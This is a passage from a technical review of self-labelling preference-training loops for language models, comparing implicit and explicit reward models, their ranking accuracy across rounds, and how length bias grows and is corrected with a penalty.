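More surprisingly, training on one problem can correct the model's answers to others. He and colleagues took six problems on which the model's most confident attempt was usually wrong and trained the model on each separately. Its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. A network uses the same parameters for every problem, so making it more decisive on one can make it more decisive on others, and on these two its confidence already favoured the correct answer.

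## How accurately does each kind of judge rank the model's answers?

How much a self-labelling loop helps depends largely on how well its judge ranks the policy's answers. Researchers usually measure this by ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the judge gives the chosen answer the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. The test labels come from people or a strong language model, and both make mistakes, so even a very good judge won't reach 100%. The accuracy also applies only to the kind of answers tested, which is a problem for a loop because each round changes the policy's answers.

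### Implicit and explicit rewards in 2024

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained two copies each of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on the same preference pairs, one as an explicit reward model and the other, using DPO, as an implicit one. They did this separately for three datasets: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF (human-rated conversations) and Arena (users' votes between chatbots). Each judge then ranked the answers in held-out pairs from its own dataset and in pairs from five other datasets.

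On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of the runs, so neither had an advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit model did better more than 90% of the time, by about three percentage points on average and seven at most. In a typical case, the implicit and explicit versions of Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback scored 81.7% and 81.6% on UltraFeedback, but 66.4% and 69.2% on the other datasets. Switching datasets lowered both judges' accuracy by far more than the gap between them.

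With Gemma-2B, Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. In one test, the judges were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but two versions of Llama-3-8B wrote the answers. The explicit reward model did better in both tests. The second is closer to a training loop, where the prompts can stay the same while the policy's answers move away from the original data.

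This pattern had exceptions when Gemma-2B learned from Arena. Its implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the explicit model on two of the other datasets, and it scored 60% on RewardBench against the explicit model's 56%. But the explicit model led on RewardBench by about seven points after training on HH-RLHF and about six after training on UltraFeedback.

Lin and colleagues then used each judge to label new answers for two rounds of iterative DPO. Ordinary DPO had brought Gemma-2B to a length-controlled win rate of 10.1%. Labels from the explicit reward model raised this to 13.6% and then 13.9%, while labels from the implicit reward raised it to 11.0% and then 11.1%. Neither judge changed during the experiment, because the algorithm computes the implicit reward from the first DPO-trained policy and keeps it for both rounds. The difference therefore reflects the quality of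 the labels rather than feedback from a judge that changes with the policy. The algorithm has no length penalty, which may have lowered the implicit reward's results more than the explicit reward model's.

### Why the exact words matter

The gap is odd because the two judges can start from the same model and be trained on the same pairs with the same loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced the gap to how each judge computes a score from the model's internal state.

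A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden representation. An explicit reward model's reward is $\langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$, the dot product of a learned vector $u$ and the representation $h_{x,y}$ of the prompt and the whole answer. An implicit reward instead uses the probability of each token in the answer. The model computes those probabilities by multiplying its representation at each position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary.

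To see how each judge learns, Razin and colleagues hold the hidden representations fixed and follow a single training step on a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. For the explicit reward model, the reward of some other answer $\bar y$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the judge currently gets the pair wrong. An answer gains reward if its representation is more like that of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. These representations largely encode meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer should gain as well.

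For the implicit reward, the formula compares every token in the new answer with every token in the two training answers. The similarity between the representations at those positions still matters, but a coefficient multiplies it. For a token $a$ in the new answer and a token $b$ in the chosen one, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p(a \mid \text{context of } b) - p(b \mid \text{context of } a) + \sum_v p(v \mid \text{context of } a)\, p(v \mid \text{context of } b)$$

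The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in both contexts the model assigns probability 0.5 to "yes", 0.4 to "sure" and 0.1 to a third word. The final sum is then 0.42. If the chosen and new answers both contain "yes", $\rho$ is 0.42 and the new answer gains reward. If the new answer contains "sure" instead, $\rho$ is −0.48 and it loses reward, even though it means the same thing. This happens because the probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the probability of "yes" takes probability from the words that could have replaced it. The coefficient is most likely to be negative for words that fit equally well in the same place, such as synonyms.

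Razin and colleagues also prove a stark result for a simplified case, in which every answer is a single token and the hidden representations stay fixed. The difference between the implicit rewards of two tokens $a$ and $b$ is then

$$\hat r(x,a) - \hat r(x,b) = \beta\, \big\langle \Delta U_a - \Delta U_b,\; h_x \big\rangle$$

where $\Delta U_a$ is the change in token $a$'s row of the unembedding matrix since training began. A training step on "yes" against "no" changes the difference between two other tokens not at all, because it alters only the rows for "yes" and "no". For tokens that never appeared in training, such as "sure" and "never", the difference stays at exactly zero and the accuracy at 50%, even once the judge fits its training data perfectly.

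An explicit reward model in the same setting can rank unseen tokens. Its vector $u$ converges in direction to the vector that separates chosen from rejected representations by the widest margin, so it eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this separator ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on how well organised the pretrained model's representations are.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

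Real training changes the representations too, so Razin and colleagues tested whether the problem persists when training updates every parameter. They took 80 training prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and wrote four agreeing answers and four disagreeing ones. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer the agreeing answers. Both kinds of judge then ranked the original answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit reward models still had an accuracy of 1.0, while the implicit rewards had an accuracy of about 0.02.

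A score of 0.02 is much worse than guessing and means that the implicit reward almost always scored the disagreeing answer higher. The negative coefficients can explain such a reversal, but the wording of the test probably contributed too. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My response would be", and two of the four rejected answers in training begin with "My judgement", so training had made the opening word "My" less likely. The result still shows that the implicit reward depended on wording instead of meaning, but ordinary paraphrases might not reverse the ranking so completely.

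The more realistic tests gave less extreme results. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback answers and translate them into French and Spanish to change their wording but not their content.

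| Training data | Test answers | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

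After training on one set of mathematical solutions, the implicit reward was close to guessing on another set, while the explicit model was almost perfect. But when trained on general chat, the implicit reward was ten points better than the explicit model at ranking mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards do as well as explicit ones or better when the subject changes, and leave the reason to future work. The last row adds little support for this, since neither judge was much better than chance.

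The ten-point advantage may not be general either. Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 72% with its implicit reward and 83% with its explicit one on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code. The two experiments also disagree about held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where Lin and colleagues found little difference and Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points. The amount of training data could explain both disagreements, since Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 pairs and Razin and colleagues used 2,000. With so few pairs, the test answers will contain more words that the implicit reward has learned little about, and an explicit reward model may not have learned enough to transfer to a new subject. Neither paper tests this explanation.

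### Judging without being able to answer

Razin and colleagues show that a rival explanation for the gap is wrong. According to that explanation, an implicit reward is harder to learn because raising the reward of a correct answer also raises the probability of writing it. The model would therefore have to learn to solve problems, whereas an explicit reward model only has to check solutions.

The proof constructs a suitable policy by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and normalising. The implicit reward of each correct answer is then exactly $\delta$ higher than that of each incorrect one, so the judge ranks every such pair correctly. The total probability of correct answers grows by at most the same factor, which is about 148 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts,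 the new policy still finds one only about once in seven billion.

The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. To test whether training does, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a correct one is believed to be hard in general. They trained the small model Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points each. On 200 new networks, its implicit reward was 99.3% accurate, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%. When they asked the same policy to write a route for each network, none of its routes were correct.

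They also ruled out two smaller differences between the judges as causes of the gap. An implicit reward uses representations from the middle of the answer, but the gap remained when they trained explicit reward models on every position in the answer. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, but the gap remained when they removed the reference model.

A self-labelling loop could not make use of the Hamiltonian-cycle judge, because its policy writes no correct routes to choose from.

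### Judging the policy's own answers

Lin et al. and Razin et al. mostly tested judges on answers that other models had written. Chen et al. tested theirs on the answers that DICE has to rank. They sampled 500 pairs of answers written by Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from the first round's training data and asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was better.

Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs. An explicit reward model trained from the same starting point on the same 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs agreed on 62.4%. Another explicit reward model, trained on 555,000 pairs, agreed on 65.6%.

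With 500 pairs, each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.02 ($\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$). All three judges are clearly better than guessing. Because they ranked the same pairs, the uncertainty in the difference between two judges depends on how often they disagree. The 7.4-point lead over the reward model trained on the same data is statistically significant at the 5% level at any possible rate of disagreement, though only just at the highest. The 4.2-point lead over the larger reward model would be significant only if the two judges disagreed on fewer than about 23% of pairs, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often they did. The 3.2-point difference between the two explicit reward models is even less certain.

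The firm result is surprising because Lin and colleagues, using the same fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and the same dataset, found the two kinds of reward equally accurate on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that an implicit reward has an advantage when it evaluates its own model's answers. This is plausible, because those answers consist of words the model often uses, and preference training has changed the probabilities of such words more than those of words it rarely uses.

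The way Chen and colleagues chose the pairs could also explain the lead. Each pair contains the answers that Zephyr's implicit reward, with the length penalty, scored highest and lowest out of 16. The implicit reward therefore tends to score the two answers far apart, while another judge might score them almost equally and rank two other answers from the batch highest and lowest. A fairer test would use random pairs, or let each judge pick its own best and worst answers and compare the resulting labels.

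Using GPT-4o as the reference matters less for the firm comparison, because both judges were trained on the same GPT-4 ratings. It matters more for the larger reward model, which was trained on other data and could disagree with GPT-4o without being less accurate about quality.

Even at 70% agreement, about three labels in ten are wrong by GPT-4o's standard. The harm depends on whether these errors follow a pattern, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, so training still moves the policy in the right direction, only more slowly. But if the judge is wrong mainly when the worse answer is longer, the errors add up and the policy learns to write longer answers.

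### Prompted self-judges

A prompted self-judge reads an answer and gives a verdict, so it may not be as sensitive to wording as the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues trained models to say whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. These judges behaved like explicit reward models and, like them, were perfectly accurate on the paraphrases. But they had learned to judge from labelled examples, whereas many self-labelling loops just prompt a general-purpose model to judge.

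Small models often rank answers inaccurately. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) measured the ranking accuracy of models with about 7 billion parameters on RewardBench and on pairs of the models' own outputs with known correct labels. None of the self-labelling methods tested exceeded about 70% accuracy, and the paper concluded that prompted judging is ineffective at this size.

Implicit-reward labels also gave better results than prompted labels when used for training. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3 on about 3,400 human-written examples, which brought its average score on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks to 80.2%. One round of training on prompted labels lowered the average to 77.6%, and a second lowered it to 77.2%. With implicit-reward labels, the average was 81.0% after one round and 80.7% after two. With prompted labels, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a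 set of elementary science questions, fell from 86.4% to 80.2% over the two rounds, while accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose slightly, from 78.4% to 79.0%.

This implicit reward drew on much less information than the one in DICE. Wang and colleagues' starting examples contained good answers but no preference pairs, so in the first round their implicit reward only measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of an answer. It still produced better labels than the prompt did.

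Chen and colleagues suggest that prompted judging may be weak partly because their scale, whole numbers from 0 to 5, is too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good. An implicit reward is continuous, so it almost never produces a tie, although a small difference in it may mean nothing. Prompted judging isn't always harmful for models of this size, since Chen and colleagues' models improved somewhat with it.

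All of these accuracy figures come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to how accurately much stronger models judge when prompted. In Song and colleagues' experiments, larger models gained more from checking their own work, which suggests that accuracy rises with capability. It is less clear that implicit rewards improve with size, because interchangeable words compete in a model of any size, though more preference data would leave fewer words untrained.

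### What happens as the answers drift

In the made-up example with a good answer, a padded one and a wrong one, the implicit reward always ranked the padded answer first, and it became harmful once few wrong answers were left to remove. Its accuracy also falls as wrong answers become rarer. It correctly ranks 50% of random pairs of different answers from the reference model, 31% of pairs from the policy after ordinary DPO, 17% after one self-labelled round and 9% after two.

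The first self-labelled round raised the policy's mean quality even though the judge was right on only 31% of pairs. The judge's few correct labels removed very bad answers, and its many mistakes were on pairs closer in quality. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so it can fail to show that a judge helps or when it stops helping.

In a real loop the judge usually moves as well. Wang and colleagues had successive versions of the implicit reward rank the same five answers to each prompt. After one round of ordinary self-labelled training, the new version and the previous one agreed on the order of only about 39% of pairs, and after a second round the figure was 46%. Two random rankings would agree on about half. Whenever two versions disagree, one of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy can't have exceeded about 70% in the first comparison or 73% in the second. (Low agreement can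 also mean that the answers are equally good, a possibility that matters for methods that use a model's consistency to filter its labels.)

Chen and colleagues measured the implicit reward's agreement with GPT-4o only in the first round, before DICE's own labels could affect the reward. Repeating the 500-pair test in the second round, with random pairs and GPT-4o as the judge, would show whether the first-round accuracy lasts.

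## Which pipelines keep improving over several rounds?

Several teams have run self-labelling loops for two to five rounds and tested the policy after each round. Some policies began to get worse in the first or second round, while others were still improving when the experiment ended. Besides the source of the labels, the experiments differed in their starting models, their prompts and how far each round moved the policy, so a decline alone doesn't show that the model's own labels caused it.

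### Two good rounds, then a drop

Chen and colleagues started DICE from Zephyr-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They took about 10,000 prompts from the same dataset and reused them in every round. For training, they mixed the self-labelled pairs with original UltraFeedback pairs, which made up half of the data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama-3.

Two other pipelines started from the same models. In one, the policy was prompted to judge its own answers. In the other, it continued DPO on UltraFeedback pairs it had already seen, without writing new answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

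| Model and training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, implicit reward (DICE) | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Llama-3, prompted self-judge | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| Llama-3, original pairs again | 18.20 | 20.22 | 21.04 | – |
| Zephyr, implicit reward (DICE) | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Zephyr, prompted self-judge | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
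| Zephyr, original pairs again | 12.69 | 13.40 | 4.96 | – |

If each comparison counts as a simple win or loss, a win rate of 20 to 25% on the benchmark's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. DICE's first-round gains of more than six points and third-round losses of almost seven are therefore well beyond chance. The second-round gains, 2.5 points for Llama-3 and 1.7 for Zephyr, are less certain. Arena-Hard results support the gain for Llama-3, whose score rose from 33.5 to 39.1 in the second round, but not for Zephyr, whose score stayed at about 18. Zephyr may therefore have stopped improving after one round.

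In the third round, Llama-3 lost about three quarters of what it had gained and Zephyr lost more than four fifths, although both remained above their starting points. This rise and fall matches the made-up example with the padded answer, where the loop helped until few wrong answers were left to remove. But the prompted self-judge on Llama-3 also lost almost five points in the third round and ended below its starting level, so the cause may be something both loops had in common. Chen and colleagues suspect the prompts, since other teams used different ones in each round.

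The worst decline in the table involves no self-labelling. Continued DPO on the original pairs, which GPT-4 had labelled, cut Zephyr's win rate from 13.4% to 5.0% in its second round, and updating the reference model between rounds didn't help. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stale data and overfitting. The same training did not harm Llama-3.

The choice of $\beta$ may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues picked it from two values using the first round's AlpacaEval 2 scores, then kept it for later rounds. The value that gives the largest gain in one round might move the policy too far by the third.

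One could measure how much of the third-round drop came from the labels by having an outside judge label the new answers, with the same prompts and settings. Chen and colleagues deliberately didn't use outside judges in their experiment.

### Own labels against an outside judge

Wang and colleagues made that comparison in their work on CREAM. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran rounds of DPO using labels from either the model's own implicit reward or an outside judge. Most of the 21,000 prompts came from the training sets of five benchmarks in science, social reasoning and mathematics, with the answers removed. The scores below are average accuracies on the corresponding test sets, in percent. Wang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 only on its own labels.

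| Model | Labels | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Own implicit reward | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama-2 | Outside judge | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |
| Llama-3 | Own implicit reward | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3 | Outside judge | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |
| Llama-2 13B | Own implicit reward | 55.41 | 54.88 | 49.33 |

Llama-2 lost more than nine points when trained on its own labels and gained ten when trained on the outside judge's. Two rounds of DPO are therefore not enough to explain its loss, though they might explain Zephyr's. The larger Llama-2 also declined, most in mathematics, where its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 36.1% to 20.8%.

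The gap between the two kinds of label is probably larger than is typical, because Wang and colleagues gave the outside judge, a reward model called InternLM2, the correct answers to the benchmark questions. The policy was in effect learning from an answer key for the same kinds of question as the test. The comparison therefore shows the value of correct answers at least as much as the value of a separate judge. It also can't show that the loop's circularity caused the damage, because equally inaccurate labels from an outside source might have had the same effect.

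With Llama-3, Wang and colleagues continued the self-labelled loop for five rounds, up to the model they call M6. After the two rounds in the table, the average fell to 79.32%, 75.55% and 68.59%. The losses grew each round, from 0.3 points in the second round to 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0 in the next three. This is roughly what the exact solution of the loop would suggest. CREAM's algorithm measures the implicit reward relative to the original model in every round, and if the training penalty is measured relative to the current policy, the total change in log-odds doubles each time. Other explanations would also fit an accelerating decline.

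Repeated prompts are again one of these. A companion run of the same length used about 9,600 prompts per round. Five rounds would need about 48,000, more than twice as many as Wang and colleagues had, so the later rounds must have reused some.

The Llama-3 run with the outside judge stopped after two rounds, and its score had already fallen by a point. Almost all of that drop came from GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.0%. A second round could evidently damage mathematical ability even when the judge had access to the right answers. Without a longer run, it is unclear whether the outside judge would have prevented the later collapse in accuracy or only delayed it.

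Wang and colleagues also prove that their self-labelled loop converges, but this doesn't rule out the fall to 68.59%. The proof splits each round into two steps. First the labels change to fit the current implicit reward, and then the policy changes to fit the labels. Neither step can raise the training loss, so the loss must eventually settle. But a low loss only means that the policy fits its labels, even if those labels are bad. The proof also compares losses between rounds as if the answers stayed the same, although the policy writes new ones each round.

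### A three-way comparison

The implicit reward did better in a comparison by Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with each of three judges: the prompted self-judge, the implicit reward and Skywork-Reward, an explicit reward model trained on outside preference data. Each round used a new random sample of about 4,000 prompts from a large instruction dataset, and the policy wrote four answers to each prompt. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

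| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted self-judge | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| Skywork-Reward | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |

This is a fairer test of an outside judge than CREAM's, because Skywork-Reward had no answer key. It still did best, but its final lead of 1.8 points over the implicit reward is small given a standard error of about 1.3 points on each figure. Without the adjustment for length, the implicit reward finished slightly ahead, 11.4% to 10.7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on other models' answers instead of Mistral's hurt the outside judge's performance.

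The prompted self-judge gained two points and then lost them, even though its model had trained on 2,000 judging examples scored by the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The other two models had no such examples, which is why the starting scores differ slightly.

Both the implicit reward and Skywork-Reward still produced gains in the third round. Math accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 37% and 38% with the implicit reward, but fell from 37.2% to 35.1% with Skywork-Reward.

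Starting from supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs, may make a loop's early labels worse, but it doesn't make a decline inevitable. The missing pairs are an obvious explanation for the failures in CREAM, since DICE's loop started with them. But Zhou and colleagues' implicit-reward loop also started without preference pairs, and it improved. Its first round brought no gains, as one might expect from such a start, but the next two did.

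### From two rounds to four with a prompted self-judge

The idea that a model could keep improving by judging itself became prominent in early 2024, when Yuan and colleagues reported steady gains with Llama 2 70B. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.94% after supervised fine-tuning (which they count as the first of three iterations), 15.38% after one self-labelled round and 20.44% after two. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the final model beat its predecessor 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%.

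These win rates are not adjusted for length, and the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the longer answers may have raised the win rates. When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a prompted self-judge, whether it kept improving depended on the measure. Its ordinary win rate rose in every round, from 16.1% to 28.4% after three, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell back to 24.0%.

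Yuan and colleagues had some evidence of real improvement. When they blindly compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, later models also did better against the supervised baseline. The model seemed to get better at judging as well, since its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, though the test set had only 541 examples. However, accuracy fell on several knowledge and reasoning benchmarks over the same two rounds, including from 57.5% to 53.1% on the harder science questions in ARC and from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K.

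The AlpacaEval gains also did not extend to mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues took this to mean that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) targets the same weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers.

Later in 2024, a team at Meta, Berkeley and New York University extended the loop to four rounds in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. The original loop trains the model to answer, and any improvement in its judging is a by-product. The team therefore also had Llama-3-8B-Instruct compare two of its own written verdicts on the same answer and choose the more accurate one. These choices became preference pairs for training the model as a judge.

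| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted self-judge | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| With added judge training | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |

These are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The plain loop improved for three rounds and then levelled off, while the loop with judge training was still improving in its fourth. Longer answers explain little of the rise, because both loops favoured the shorter answer when scores were close, and average length stayed near 2,000 characters. The difference was smaller on Arena-Hard, where the plain loop finished at 27.3% and the loop with judge training at 29.1%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

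The added training also had problems. By the second round, the model preferred the verdict that gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63% in the first. In the last two rounds, the team trained the model only on answers.

The plain loop improved by ten points even though its judge agreed with GPT-4 on only 53 to 57% of 170 answer pairs in all four rounds (guessing would give 50%). Most of those pairs probably contained answers of similar quality, whereas training used the best and worst of seven answers. On pairs chosen that way, agreement was 55% after the first round and 64% after the fourth, which was apparently enough to produce the improvement.

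Chen and colleagues also used a prompted self-judge with a Llama-3 model, but their run peaked at 21.8% and failed in the third round. Several things may explain the difference. The Meta-led team first fine-tuned its model on examples of judging, which Chen and colleagues did not do. It also averaged eleven verdicts on each answer, which turns a coarse five-point scale into a much finer one. Finally, it drew 5,000 prompts for each round from a pool of 20,000.

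An outside judge doesn't always beat a loop like this. When the team replaced the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, the first round ended at 24.6%, slightly below the starting point. The team suspects that Starling's bias toward long answers caused the drop. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) used a different outside judge with the same base model and reached 38.8%, almost level with the best self-labelled result.

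### Why the results are hard to compare

The amount of training in a round varies between papers. Wang and colleagues trained on roughly 9,600 pairs per round with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Zhou and colleagues made two passes over about 4,000 pairs per round, at half that learning rate. Their three rounds may therefore have moved the policy less than two rounds did for Wang and colleagues. In the idealised loop, extra rounds only loosen the original penalty, so a policy that takes smaller steps should reach its peak later. The implicit-reward loop on Mistral-7B may not have moved the policy far enough for it to decline.

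The benchmarks also differ. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge answers to everyday requests, while Wang and colleagues checked for exact answers to exam-style questions. A policy can improve on one and get worse on the other, as Llama 2 70B seems to have done.

Fresh prompts may help, since the loops of Zhou and colleagues and the Meta-led team used them and kept improving for longer than DICE. But fresh prompts are not enough on their own, because Llama-2 declined in CREAM while its prompts were still new, and so did the prompted self-judge on Mistral-7B.

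The strength of the starting model doesn't reliably predict which pipelines keep improving either. Wang and colleagues suggest that self-labelling works poorly for models with a weaker foundation, which fits the contrast between Llama-2 and Llama-3. But they also tried a Llama-3 model that had not been through Meta's instruction training. It averaged only 34.5% after fine-tuning, then 33.6% after one self-labelled round and 35.6% after two. This much weaker model didn't decline as Llama-2 did.

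There is also little evidence on larger models and longer runs. Only Yuan and colleagues used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and they ran two self-labelled rounds. They also used Claude 2's comparisons to decide when to stop each round, which could have hidden a decline. The longest self-labelled run lasted five rounds and used an 8-billion-parameter model. In the direct comparisons, the outside judges labelled data for only two or three rounds, too few to show that a fixed judge keeps working for longer.

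A cleaner experiment would use the same model, prompts and training settings with three sources of labels: an outside judge, an implicit reward that updates every round, and a frozen copy of the implicit reward from the first round. If the updating version did worse than the frozen one, the feedback between policy and judge would be the likely cause. If both declined together, the labels would probably have been too inaccurate from the start. Lin and colleagues used a frozen implicit reward for two rounds on Gemma-2B but did not compare it with an updating one.

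## Does self-labelling amplify biases?

A policy's answers could get longer every round for at least three reasons. The original preference data may already have favoured long answers. The judge may favour length more than its training data did. Or a small preference from either source may grow, because each round's labels depend on the previous round's policy. Only this growth is bias amplification, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

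### What would show that a bias is growing

Answers can get longer every round even if the judge isn't getting worse. In the earlier example, the policy's probability of giving the padded answer rose every round, although the judge's ranking never changed. A fixed external judge would have the same effect in a pipeline that measures the training penalty from the latest policy.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by measuring two things after each round. The first is the length of the policy's answers to the same prompts, along with their quality on a measure that doesn't reward length. The second is the judge's preference for length, which they could test by having each version of the judge rank the same pairs of answers that differ in length but not in quality. The frozen-judge run suggested earlier would serve as the comparison.

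### Where DICE's length bias came from

Chen and colleagues suggest that the 1,031-character gap between chosen and rejected answers in DICE's first round comes from annotators' preference for wordy answers. However, their plot of UltraFeedback, the dataset this implicit reward was learned from, shows almost no average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers. The labels could still have favoured length if the longer answers were worse in other ways, but a bias inherited from annotators does not obviously explain the gap on its own.

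Some of the gap comes from how DICE selects pairs. It compares the best of 16 answers with the worst, and if rewards and lengths are roughly normally distributed, this makes the gap about three times as large as it would be for random pairs. The same judge would then favour longer answers by about 330 characters on random pairs.

The formula for the implicit reward probably contributes too. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and its average over the policy's own answers is

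$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}_t\big]$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the two models' predictions for token $t$. A divergence is never negative, so each further token adds to the reward on average. If the average contribution is 0.05 per token and $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer that is 250 tokens longer (roughly 1,000 characters) tends to earn 1.25 more reward. This can happen even if the labels had no length bias, and it can happen again every round, because DICE always compares the policy with its predecessor. An explicit reward model doesn't add up tokens in this way.

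### The length penalty

DICE corrects the bias by subtracting $\alpha\,|y|$ from an answer's implicit reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. An automatic search picks the $\alpha$ that brings the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. The search takes little compute because each trial value only requires re-ranking the stored answers, without training. In the first round, it gave $\alpha = 0.023$, which changed the average difference from 1,031 characters to −21.

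Chen and colleagues tested the penalty on Zephyr, apparently for one round only. They trained either on self-labelled pairs alone or on an equal mix of self-labelled pairs and replayed UltraFeedback pairs. Zephyr started with a length-controlled win rate of 12.69% on AlpacaEval 2 and a raw win rate of 10.71%.

| Replayed data | Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
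|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| None | Fitted (0.023) | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| None | Twice the fitted value | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |
| Half | None | 15.92% | 19.08% | 2,600 |
| Half | Fitted (0.023) | 19.03% | 17.67% | 1,848 |
| Half | Twice the fitted value | 14.91% | 10.80% | 1,185 |

Without replay or a penalty, the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. With the fitted penalty, it rose by 6.2 points. Most of the gain therefore depended on a penalty that the designers supplied, and doubling that penalty removed most of the gain.

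Replay didn't fix the length bias. Without a length penalty, answers were as long with replayed data as without it, even though the replayed pairs were balanced in length. Among the runs with replay, the one with no penalty had the highest raw win rate, so a developer who chose a run by that number alone would have kept the bias.

Correcting the labels also worked better than correcting the training loss. When Chen and colleagues left the labels unchanged and added a length penalty to the loss, the better of two settings reached a length-controlled win rate of 16.3%. The stronger penalty produced answers about as long as those from DICE's fitted penalty (2,030 characters against 2,109), but its win rate was almost three points lower.

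### Signs of growth over rounds

Chen and colleagues don't report answer lengths for later rounds, but their win rates give a rough indication of length. A model's raw win rate tends to exceed its length-controlled one when its answers are long. In the six runs above and the two with a penalty in the loss, the difference between the two win rates rises almost exactly in step with length, from −5.3 points at 876 characters to about +3 at 2,600. The table below gives the same difference, in percentage points, for the main three-round experiments.

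| Model and judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, implicit reward with penalty | −1.98 | −1.36 | −0.55 | +1.28 |
| Llama-3, implicit reward with penalty | −2.70 | +0.69 | +3.44 | +5.57 |
| Zephyr, prompted self-judge | −1.98 | +2.45 | +3.75 | +3.28 |
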